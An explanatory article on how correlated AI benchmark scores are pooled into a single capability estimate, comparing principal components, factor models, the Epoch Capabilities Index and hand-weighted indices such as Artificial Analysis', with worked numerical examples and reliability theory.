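# Aggregating correlated AI benchmark scores into one capability estimate: principal components versus selection

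## The problem: many correlated tests, one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to compare language models, and they run many because each one covers a narrow range of skills. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 rows of language benchmarks in the release report for Qwen3.5 and 43 in the one for Kimi K2.5. The scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, a model that does well at competition mathematics usually does well at coding too. Analysts might therefore replace the whole list with one number per model, an estimate of its general capability. They can get that number by pooling all the scores they have or by relying on a few benchmarks they have reason to trust. Which method works better depends on how noisy the tests are, how much they overlap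 and what the number is for.

### The score matrix

Both approaches start from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In the invented example below, models A to D came out six months apart, scores are percentages, and a dash marks a test that nobody ran.

| Model | Reading | Maths | Science | Coding | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 20 | 30 | – | – |
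| B | 94 | 40 | 50 | 25 | – |
| C | 97 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 10 |
| D | – | 80 | 75 | 55 | 30 |

The gaps follow a pattern. Nobody bothers to run an easy old reading test on D, and the Agents test, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, did not exist when A and B came out. Real matrices are much emptier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of the cells. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Popular models on popular tests made up a disproportionate share of the filled cells.

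Missing scores make the plain average of each row misleading. B averages 52.3 over its four tests and C averages 50.4 over its five, although C beats B on three of the four tests they share. C's average is lower only because it includes the hard Agents test, for which B has no score. On the four shared tests, C averages 60.5.

Columns also differ in scale. Maths scores in the table range over 60 points and Agents scores over 20, and some real benchmarks do not report percentages at all. Analysts therefore usually standardise each column first, which turns every score into a z-score:

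z = (score − column mean) ÷ column standard deviation

The Maths column has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so D's 80 becomes +1.34. Science has the same mean but a standard deviation of 16.2, so D's 75 becomes +1.54. D stands out more in Science, despite the lower raw score. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual reason for standardising, which is that the benchmarks with the widest spread would otherwise dominate every comparison. Standardising doesn't solve the problem of missing scores. Only C and D have Agents scores, so C gets a z-score of −1 just for being the lower of the two.

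The Pearson correlation between two columns is the average product of their z-scores, taken over the models that have both scores. It is +1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. For Maths and Science it is 0.90. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with the model's rank in that column and then applies the same formula. B and C swap ranks between Maths and Science, and with only four models that one swap lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.80.

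Rank correlation can also be higher than Pearson correlation. A, B and C finish in the same order in Reading and Maths, so the rank correlation between the two tests is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.90 because C's lead over B shrinks from 20 points in Maths to 3 points in Reading, where both score close to the maximum. Scores on real benchmarks also compress near the maximum. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses rank correlation on its *Benchmark correlations* page, and finds a median of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks.

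Correlations computed from only a handful of models are unreliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave and found a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

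A correlation of 0.90 means that a straight line through the Maths scores accounts for about 80% of the variance in Science (the square of 0.90). The Science column therefore partly repeats the Maths column, and five such columns hold much less information than five uncorrelated ones. Repeats are still useful, because averaging two noisy measurements of the same skill cancels some of the noise, but they can also unintentionally skew a pooled score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in their own method, even though the questions would be the same.

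### Why people want a single number

Much of the demand comes from saturation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when differences in its scores can no longer separate models of different capability. The Reading benchmark in the table is close to that point, with B at 94 and C at 97. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that scores near the ceiling often fail to separate models in ways that matter for practical use. The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends on how near the ceiling scores must be. In the data behind *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a price index for AI services, one benchmark counted as saturated with a threshold of 2% from the ceiling, three at 5% and six at 10%.

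Tests that are too hard also fail to distinguish between models. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's plain-language companion to the paper, explains that models improve so quickly that they spend only a short time in the range where a given test can distinguish them. A scale built from tests of rising difficulty can track them for longer. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks.

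Old and new models also often have no tests in common. A and D overlap only on Maths and Science. If nobody had run those two tests on A, we could compare A and D only indirectly, through B and C, which share tests with both.

A long, continuous series also helps to spot a change of pace. If several benchmarks saturate in quick succession, models may be improving faster, or the benchmarks may only have been similarly difficult. With models and benchmarks on one scale, Ho and colleagues could fit a trend with a single bend. They found one in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast. Their method is better at flagging a possible acceleration than at confirming one. In simulations it usually caught a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the runs that contained none. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,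 adopted a similar measure in its report on Claude Mythos Preview and still uses it to track the trajectory of capabilities in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Other researchers want a capability score mainly to separate general capability from safety. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, the apparent progress in safety may just be progress in capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) proposed checking for this by computing a capability score for each model from ordinary benchmarks, then taking the rank correlation of that score with the safety benchmark. The capability score is the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most across models. Two years later, Wang and colleagues instead averaged standardised scores on two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA. When they also used each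 exam separately, the result depended on how the safety benchmark was scored. On R-Judge, where a model judges whether recorded agent behaviour was unsafe, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe cases, and 0.16 when they counted only how often the model recognised the safe ones.

### Pooling, selection and mixtures of the two

Pooling combines all available scores into one number, using an average, a principal component or a fitted scale like the ECI. Selection means running or counting only some of the benchmarks, either as the measure itself or as a basis for predicting the others. One argument for selection is that it saves money and time. A full round of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, and developers repeat it many times while they train a model. The other argument is that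 scores overlap. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) concludes that they are redundant enough for a few benchmarks to predict the rest.

In practice, many indices both select benchmarks and pool them. Often the selection comes first. The Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis averages a short, hand-picked list of tests in four equally weighted categories. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* pools about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index for that one domain. Selection can also come after pooling. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted their prediction method to the whole matrix and then searched for the five benchmarks that best predicted the rest, with a median error of 3.93 points. Their short list saves work on the next model, but finding it required a large matrix that other people had already paid for.

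### Precision and robustness to test choice

A capability estimate can be wrong because the tests are noisy, or because other tests would have produced a different estimate. Precision is how small the error from noise is in a model's estimate when the set of benchmarks stays fixed. Robustness to test choice is how little an estimate, a ranking or a trend changes when the benchmarks are replaced with others of the same kind.

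Rows B and C show the difference. Suppose the Science test has 2,500 questions. A score near 50% then has a standard error of about one point from the choice of questions, so B's five-point lead over C is too large to attribute to chance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would fall to half a point. On Maths, however, C leads by 20 points, and that test could be just as long. Lengthening the Science test measures performance in Science more precisely without helping to settle which model is better. A quiz with ten questions from each of the five benchmarks would be less precise, with a standard error of up to seven points, but no single subject could decide the result.

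Precision is the easier of the two to report, since anyone with question-level results can calculate it. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, has 1,000 tasks, and its developers ran each one three times per model. Between 85% and 92% of the error variance came from differences between tasks, so adding tasks would have reduced the error more than further reruns, which would have helped little. The precision of a pooled score depends mainly on how many benchmarks a model has been tested on. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the typical standard error falls from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest, because evaluators test leading models on more benchmarks. But scores for the very strongest models can still be imprecise. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which left its pooled score with wide error bars.

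*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured how robust model rankings are to the choice of tasks, using about 55 models and SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. When the researchers compared the top three places, almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another. Rankings can also depend on the mix of questions within a benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) simulated test sets of 1,000 questions with different mixes of subjects and found that the mix could reverse the order of two models even when the leaderboard as a whole stayed broadly the same.

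Adding more questions of the same sort does not solve this problem, because part of any score is an advantage that the model has on that particular benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows that this advantage stays in the result however many tasks the benchmark contains, so averaging it out requires other benchmarks.

### Level, ranking and trend

A change of tests can also affect some features of the scores and not others. A model's level is its score. Averaging Maths and Science gives C a level of 52.5 and D a level of 77.5. Replacing Maths with Agents lowers both levels by 25 points, to 27.5 and 52.5, but leaves the models' order and the gap between them unchanged. Levels dropped in a similar way in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its index with harder ones. The top score fell from 73 to 50, as the news site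 The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark...*, although no model had become worse.

A ranking changes when a new test suits some models better than others, as with B and C in Science, but not when every model's score shifts equally. Models with close scores are the most likely to swap places. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier advances 0.55 units a year. First place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year...*. Because the gaps are so narrow, it is much less certain which model is best than how far this year's models are ahead of those from two years ago.

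A trend over time depends on the sizes of the gaps between models as well as on their order. On Maths, the four models improve by 20 points per release. On Science they gain 20, lose 5 and then gain 30, which looks like a stall followed by a sudden acceleration, though only B and C have changed places. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection to every existing measure of AI progress. It argues that stretching the scale roughly preserves the order, but the size of a step comes from the assumptions of whoever built the scale. Benchmark designers also target whatever separates current models, so a bend in a pooled trend may come partly from a change in the tests. The essay concedes that the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks.

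Knowing the broad trend may not be enough to tell whether progress is accelerating. Anthropic compared the recent slope of its pooled scale with the earlier slope, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on which earlier model it used as the turning point. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because a different, equally reasonable set could have raised or lowered the newest model's score.

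## How pooled scores are computed

Pooling methods differ mainly in where the weights come from. Principal component analysis derives them from the correlations between benchmarks. The ECI estimates them along with each benchmark's difficulty. Other indices use weights chosen by hand.

### The first principal component, step by step

The Reading, Maths and Science columns of the invented table are enough to show the whole calculation. The only missing score is model D's Reading score, because nobody ran Reading on that model.

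Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so an analyst may first stretch the two ends of the scale with a logit transformation:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The logit transformation turns a score of 50% into 0, 60% into 0.41 and 97% into 3.48. C's 20-point lead over B in Maths becomes 0.81 logits, and its 3-point lead in Reading becomes 0.72. The rationale for treating these leads as almost equal is that going from 94% to 97% halves the number of errors. That is sensible if the remaining errors are real failures, but not if they come from wrong answer keys. The transformation also amplifies noise at high scores. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.06 logits for a score of 50% and 0.19 for a score of 97%. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the analyst must cap it, and the choice of cap matters because 99% corresponds to 4.6 logits and 99.9% to 6.9. Many analysts skip the transformation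 and use raw percentages.

The next step, standardising, gives every column a variance of 1, which assumes that a benchmark's spread is unrelated to its importance. It also makes each z-score depend on which models are in the sample, so adding ten weak models to the table changes model D's z-scores even though its results stay the same.

Computing a principal component requires a complete matrix, so the analyst must drop D, drop Reading or fill in D's missing Reading score. The simplest option is to fill it with the column average of 2.24 logits, or about 90%, but that would place D, the strongest model in the table, below B and C on Reading. A common alternative is to start from the average, compute PC1, use it to predict the missing score, put the prediction in the cell and repeat until the value settles. Here it settles at 99.8%.

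The fourth step finds the weights. Let R be the correlation matrix, which holds the correlation of every benchmark with every other and has ones on its diagonal. Among all weight vectors w whose squared entries sum to one, PC1 uses the one that makes the variance of the weighted sum as large as possible. It is the leading eigenvector of R, the solution of

Rw = λw

with the largest λ. That λ is the variance of the component. Each standardised benchmark contributes a variance of 1, so dividing λ by the number of benchmarks gives the share of variance that PC1 explains. The sign of w is arbitrary, and analysts flip it if necessary so that higher means better.

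Finally, each model's score is its row of z-scores multiplied by the weights and added up. The result depends heavily on the one cell that nobody measured:

| | Gap filled with column average | Gap filled by repeated prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (Reading, Maths, Science) | 0.48, 0.64, 0.60 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.57 |
| Variance explained | 77% | 97% |
| Score of A | −2.37 | −2.25 |
| Score of B | −0.04 | −0.39 |
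| Score of C | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Score of D | 1.80 | 2.54 |

Both versions rank the models in the same order, but D's lead over C is twice as large when the missing score is filled with the predicted value instead of the average. With the average, the step from C to D is 1.8 times as large as the step from B to C. With the predicted value, it is five times as large, which would look like a sharp acceleration. The explained variance also rises by 20 points, because the predicted score lies exactly on the component used to predict it. A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence for a single dimension when many of the cells were filled using the same component.

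The weights in the right-hand column are nearly equal, so PC1 is close to a plain average of z-scores. This is typical when all the benchmarks correlate strongly. PC1 differs more from the plain average when some benchmarks correlate with the rest and others do not.

### Components and common factors

A principal component is a summary of the scores at hand. A common factor is a hypothesis about what produced them. The simplest factor model is

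z-score = loading × general factor + remainder

where the remainder holds noise and whatever skill is peculiar to that benchmark. If remainders on different benchmarks are unrelated, two benchmarks correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

PCA does not separate the shared part from the remainder. It maximises total variance, including the part that belongs to one benchmark alone. Suppose that p benchmarks all correlate with one another at r. The factor then accounts for a share r of the variance, while PC1 explains

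(1 + (p − 1) × r) ÷ p

With three benchmarks and a correlation of r = 0.5 between each pair, PC1 explains 67% of the variance and the common factor explains 50%. With three uncorrelated benchmarks, PC1 still explains a third of the variance, even though there is no common factor. The gap between PC1 and the factor shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows.

In this symmetrical case, both methods weight the benchmarks equally and rank the models identically. Their results differ when one benchmark is much noisier than the others, because a factor model can attribute that benchmark's odd results to the remainder, whereas PC1 has no term for measurement error. Neither method identifies the shared quantity, which could be reasoning ability, or could be model size or the amount of training data if those raise all the scores together.

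### Two uses of principal components

*Safetywashing* used PC1 as a reference measure for other tests. It analysed scores on twelve benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles, separately for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. It standardised the raw scores without applying a logit. PC1 explained 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. The chat figure adds little information beyond the average correlation between benchmarks, which was 0.675 for those models. Under the formula above, twelve benchmarks that all correlated at exactly that level would give 70.2%.

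Among the paper's listed examples, capability scores ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen chat model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The units have no meaning outside the paper's sample, but this didn't affect the next step, which used only ranks. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which a language model grades the replies, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the capability score. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, had a rank correlation of 0.62. The researchers counted correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that both tests of "alignment" with human preferences largely measure capability.

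Later work, including that of Wang and colleagues, still computes correlations but uses a different capability measure. Epoch AI correlates individual capability benchmarks with the ECI. Those benchmarks are also inputs to the ECI, so some of the correlation is automatic. *Safetywashing* avoided this by excluding the safety tests from the component.

The other early use was prediction. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to forecast how larger models would perform without training any themselves. They collected scores for 77 public base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They filled in missing scores by repeatedly predicting them from PC1, but this could hardly affect the result because less than 1% of the scores were missing.

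Each benchmark's scores were centred on zero but not standardised, since most already lay between 0 and 1. Benchmarks with a wide spread therefore counted for more. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a text, ran from 27% to 89%, while those on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, ran from about 32% to 60%. TruthfulQA scores also did not rise steadily with model size. Pythia-70M, one of the smallest models, scored 48%, and Llama-65B scored 43%. A benchmark that varies little and correlates only weakly with the others gets little weight in PC1, whereas a plain average of the eight benchmarks would give it an eighth.

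PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together about 97%. PC1 was roughly a weighted average of everything, the next component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the last mainly programming. Ruan and colleagues kept all three because three gave the most reliable predictions across their tasks. For each new task they then fitted

expected score = h × σ(β₁PC1 + β₂PC2 + β₃PC3 + α)

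where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and h allows for a maximum slightly below 100%. The weights β differ from task to task. For tasks in which a model acts as an agent, for example, the fit relied heavily on a programming benchmark. The method thus gives up on a single ranking and produces a separate mixture of capabilities for every target.

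To test it, they fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2 7B and predicted the performance of the 30 larger ones. On four tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly with scale, the components predicted far better than training computation did. The researchers also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions were reasonable, though one was somewhat off.

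Within each model family, PC1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, with an R² above 0.9. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats this as both a success and a problem, because if scale raises all scores together, PC1 may be little more than a proxy for model size. Ordinary factor models have the same problem because psychologists designed them for people, so they don't account for model size. Kearns also argues that components without a term for measurement error fit the peculiarities of the benchmarks in the pool.

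Kearns proposes an alternative, the structured capabilities model, in which model size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores with some error. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, it removed the dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the observational scaling approach. Even if PC1 is an excellent predictor, it could measure the budget spent on a model rather than the model's intelligence.

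### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. It gives every AI model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then assumes that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply, but WeirdML covers a wider range of capabilities.

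If the benchmark parameters are known, a single score is enough for a rough capability estimate:

C = D + logit(score) ÷ α

A model that scores 25% on ARC-AGI has an ECI of 140.2, and one that scores 39% on WeirdML has an ECI of 139.8. By this measure the two are about equally capable, although they have taken no test in common. The ECI calculation leaves out missing scores. Comparing the models by PC1 would require filling in those scores first.

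The parameters are not known in advance, so they are all estimated together. A benchmark is estimated to be hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, which works only if enough models have scores on several benchmarks to link them. In 2025 Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer.

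Their method was regularised least squares. It looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores as small as possible, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the quantity to minimise:

Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1 ÷ (M + 2B − 2) × [Σ (α² + D²) + Σ C²]

With M models and B benchmarks, the fit has M + 2B − 2 free parameters. Each model has one parameter, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. Two are subtracted because the data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left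 253 free parameters for 1,324 scores.

This version had two weak points. New benchmarks tend to have mostly low scores, which lie on the flat part of the curve, and the researchers thought the fit probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are. The error bars were also improvised. They showed how far one model's capability had to move before the fit became 5% worse, which measures the fit's sensitivity rather than a probability.

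A deeper limit is that the method assumes a single capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers kept one dimension because it was the simplest to try and the results agreed with users' experience. They also found that the scale tracks the length of the tasks models can complete.

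### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which returns a probability distribution for each parameter instead of one best value. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, while older pages list about 40 benchmarks.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a raw 62% becomes 49%. It also corrects for known faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had an error rate of 43%, so a raw score of 57% counts as 100%. If a model has been run at several settings, Epoch AI uses only its best score on each benchmark. This captures what the model can do at its best, but slightly favours models tested at many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

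The fit then treats each observed score as a draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range between 0 and 1. The mean μ is the expected score from the logistic formula. Each benchmark has its own noise level, s, and the standard deviation of a score is

2s × √(μ × (1 − μ))

The noise is greatest at 50%, where it equals s, and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Benchmarks that fit the general pattern badly get a larger s and so have less influence on the result. If a benchmark has few scores, its estimated slope and noise level stay close to what is typical of the other benchmarks unless its data support different values. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, but then uses all its scores.

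These formulas also show how the ECI handles saturation. If ARC-AGI's noise level is 0.1, a score of 50% has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The curve rises by 5.25 percentage points per ECI point there, so the score determines a model's ECI to within about 1.9 points. At 99%, the standard deviation is only 2 percentage points, but the curve rises by just 0.2 percentage points per ECI point, so the score determines the ECI only to within about 10 points and gets roughly a twenty-fifth of the weight. ARC-AGI scores for the strongest models therefore lose influence automatically while scores for weaker models keep theirs, and no one has to decide that the benchmark has become too easy.

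PC1 has no such mechanism, because it multiplies every score on a benchmark by the same weight, whether the model got 50% or 99%. If this year's models have saturated a benchmark, their identical scores on it bring their pooled scores closer together. A logit transformation would spread the benchmark scores out again, but would mostly magnify noise. PC1 can still separate models over a wide range if the pool mixes easy and hard tests, as Ruan and colleagues found for models whose training computation differed by about five orders of magnitude. But every model then needs scores on all the tests.

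The ECI is imprecise for a model that scores near 100% on every test, because there are no harder tests to measure it. The fit also does not correct for selective reporting. A missing score biases the estimate upwards if a developer ran the test and withheld a poor result, but not if nobody ran it. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk in its *FAQ* and reduces it by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards.

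Epoch AI still uses least squares for its indices of single domains, such as mathematics or software engineering. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates only the capabilities, using scores from the domain in question. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics tests than its overall level suggests. This gap does not show that models have improved faster in mathematics over the long run, because the method scales every domain to advance at the same overall pace.

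### What the anchors do to the intervals

The raw scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes two models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's position follows from

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) ÷ (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of parameter values, and Epoch AI applies this conversion to each one. A model's published ECI is the mean of the results, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchors score exactly 130 and 150 every time, so they have no interval. The uncertainty about their capability is included in the intervals of all the other models, which describe positions relative to the anchors.

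The effect of an error in the gap between the anchors grows with a model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the true gap is 5% larger than estimated and the other models' distances from Claude 3.5 Sonnet are correct, a model at 140 drops by half a point and a model at 170 by almost two. The intervals in Epoch AI's table of ECI values show a similar pattern. They are 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (at 149.6), 6.4 for Claude Fable 5 (at 162.5), and 39 for a weak 2023 model (at 54.3). Weak models' intervals are also wide because these models have fewer informative scores. Distance doesn't explain every wide interval, since GPT-4o's is 6.5 points wide even though the model is close to the lower anchor.

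Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. An error in the anchors moves neighbouring models in the same direction, so the difference between them can be more certain than either position. The right check is to compute the difference within each plausible set of values and see how often it changes sign.

The intervals also take the list of benchmarks as given. They measure precision, but not how much the scores would change with different benchmarks. Measuring that requires refitting with other benchmarks. Any refit with new data can also change the scores of models that have no new results, because it changes the estimated difficulties. Epoch AI says it may eventually revisit the anchors too.

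### Weights chosen by hand

A weighted average needs none of this machinery. Someone picks the tests, decides what each is worth and adds up the scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, in use since November 2026:

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, office workflows (5%); GDP.pdf, questions on long documents (5%) |
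| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific command-line tasks (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, difficult exam questions (10%) |

The index does not standardise scores, so a test's influence on the ranking depends on how much models' scores differ as well as on its stated weight. A 20-point lead on FrontierCode adds 3 points to the index, while a 5-point lead on HLE-Diamond adds half a point. If most models score alike on a test, it hardly affects their order, whatever its weight.

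The formula used to convert a benchmark's results can change how much the benchmark affects the index. AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, which measure relative strength from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The benchmark's official weight is 15%, so an extra 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that effect without changing the official weight. The ECI avoids such choices by leaving out Elo-style benchmarks.

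Because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under common conditions, it does not need to combine scores from different sources. It replaces outdated tests, and it changed the list five times between January and October 2026. The October revision removed four tests, including the full version of Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis has also changed how it weights categories. Agent tasks made up 25% of the index in January and 34% in June, and knowledge work, the category that succeeded them, makes up 25%.

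One advantage of the hand-weighted index is that, within a version, adding a new model does not change older models' scores, because the weights do not depend on which models are in the sample. In PC1 and the ECI, adding a model can change the others' scores. Hand-set weights can also reflect what users care about, such as whether coding matters more than physics. A principal component instead gives weight to benchmarks that move together, and the ECI to those that best locate a model on the common scale, regardless of which skills matter more to users.

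### The methods compared

| | PC1 | ECI (Bayesian version) | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| How weights arise | From correlations between benchmarks in the sample | From each benchmark's fitted slope and noise, and how close its difficulty is to the model's capability | The firm sets them; actual influence also depends on the spread of scores |
| Missing scores | Analyst must fill them or drop rows or columns | Fit uses only the observed scores; benchmarks need enough models in common | The firm runs the tests itself |
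| Saturated tests | Keep the same weight for all models, so strong models bunch together | Lose influence for strong models and keep it for weaker ones | Keep their weight until the firm replaces them |
| Uncertainty reported | None unless the analyst adds a separate calculation | 90% credible intervals relative to two anchors, with the benchmark list held fixed | The index is a single figure; repeated runs reduce noise on some tests |

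## Theory: when pooling beats selecting, and when it does not

Adding benchmarks to a pool helps or hurts depending on what the benchmarks have in common besides general capability. To see why, add a second shared factor to the simple factor model:

z-score = a × G + b × F + e

G is the general factor and e is the remainder, as before. F is a group factor, an ability such as mathematics that matters for only some of the benchmarks. The loadings a and b set how strongly the score depends on G and F. If G and F each have a variance of 1 and the three parts are uncorrelated, then a², b² and the variance of e add up to 1. Averaging over benchmarks shrinks e, but it doesn't shrink F if most of the pool shares it.

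### Averaging interchangeable tests

Suppose first that there is no group factor and that every pair of benchmarks correlates at r. Each benchmark then has a loading of √r on G and a remainder with variance 1 − r. In an average of k benchmarks, the general part keeps its variance of r. The remainders partly cancel, and their variance falls to (1 − r) ÷ k. The reliability of the average is the general part's share of the total:

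r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table uses r = 0.7, close to the median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between real benchmarks. The last column gives the typical error, in standard deviations of G, of the best estimate of G from the average.

| Benchmarks averaged | Reliability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
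| 10 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Going from one benchmark to three raises reliability by 0.175, while going from five to ten raises it by only 0.04, because each new benchmark reduces an error that the earlier ones have already reduced. Solving the formula for k gives the number of benchmarks needed for a given reliability. At r = 0.7, a reliability of 0.90 takes four benchmarks, 0.95 takes nine and 0.99 takes 43. At r = 0.5, the same targets take nine, 19 and 99. A short list therefore loses little reliability when benchmarks correlate strongly, and under these assumptions it doesn't matter which benchmarks it includes.

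Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose an analyst looks only at recent leading models, and the standard deviation of their general capability is half that of the full sample, while the remainders stay the same size. Reliability then drops from 0.70 to 0.37 for one benchmark, from 0.92 to 0.74 for five, and from 0.96 to 0.85 for ten. Five benchmarks may therefore be enough to tell this year's models from those of two years ago but too few to rank this year's leaders.

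### Six tests, four of them in mathematics

Now suppose six benchmarks each load 0.7 on G, and four of them, all maths benchmarks, also load 0.6 on a shared maths factor. Any two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85, and every other pair at 0.7² = 0.49. The remainder has a variance of 0.15 on each maths benchmark and 0.51 on each of the other two.

Give each maths benchmark a weight of u and each of the others a weight of v. The variance of the weighted sum then has three sources:

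- general factor: 0.49 × (4u + 2v)²
- maths factor: 0.36 × (4u)² = 5.76u²
- remainders: 4 × 0.15u² + 2 × 0.51v² = 0.6u² + 1.02v²

The squared correlation between the sum and G is the first line divided by the total of all three lines. With equal weights (u = v = 1), it is 17.64 ÷ 25.02, or 0.71.

For PC1, the equation Rw = λw reduces to two lines, because all the maths benchmarks get the same weight and so do the other two:

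3.55u + 0.98v = λu
1.96u + 1.49v = λv

The largest solution is λ = 4.25, with v = 0.71u, so PC1 gives each maths benchmark 1.4 times the weight of a non-maths one. Its squared correlation with G falls to 0.68.

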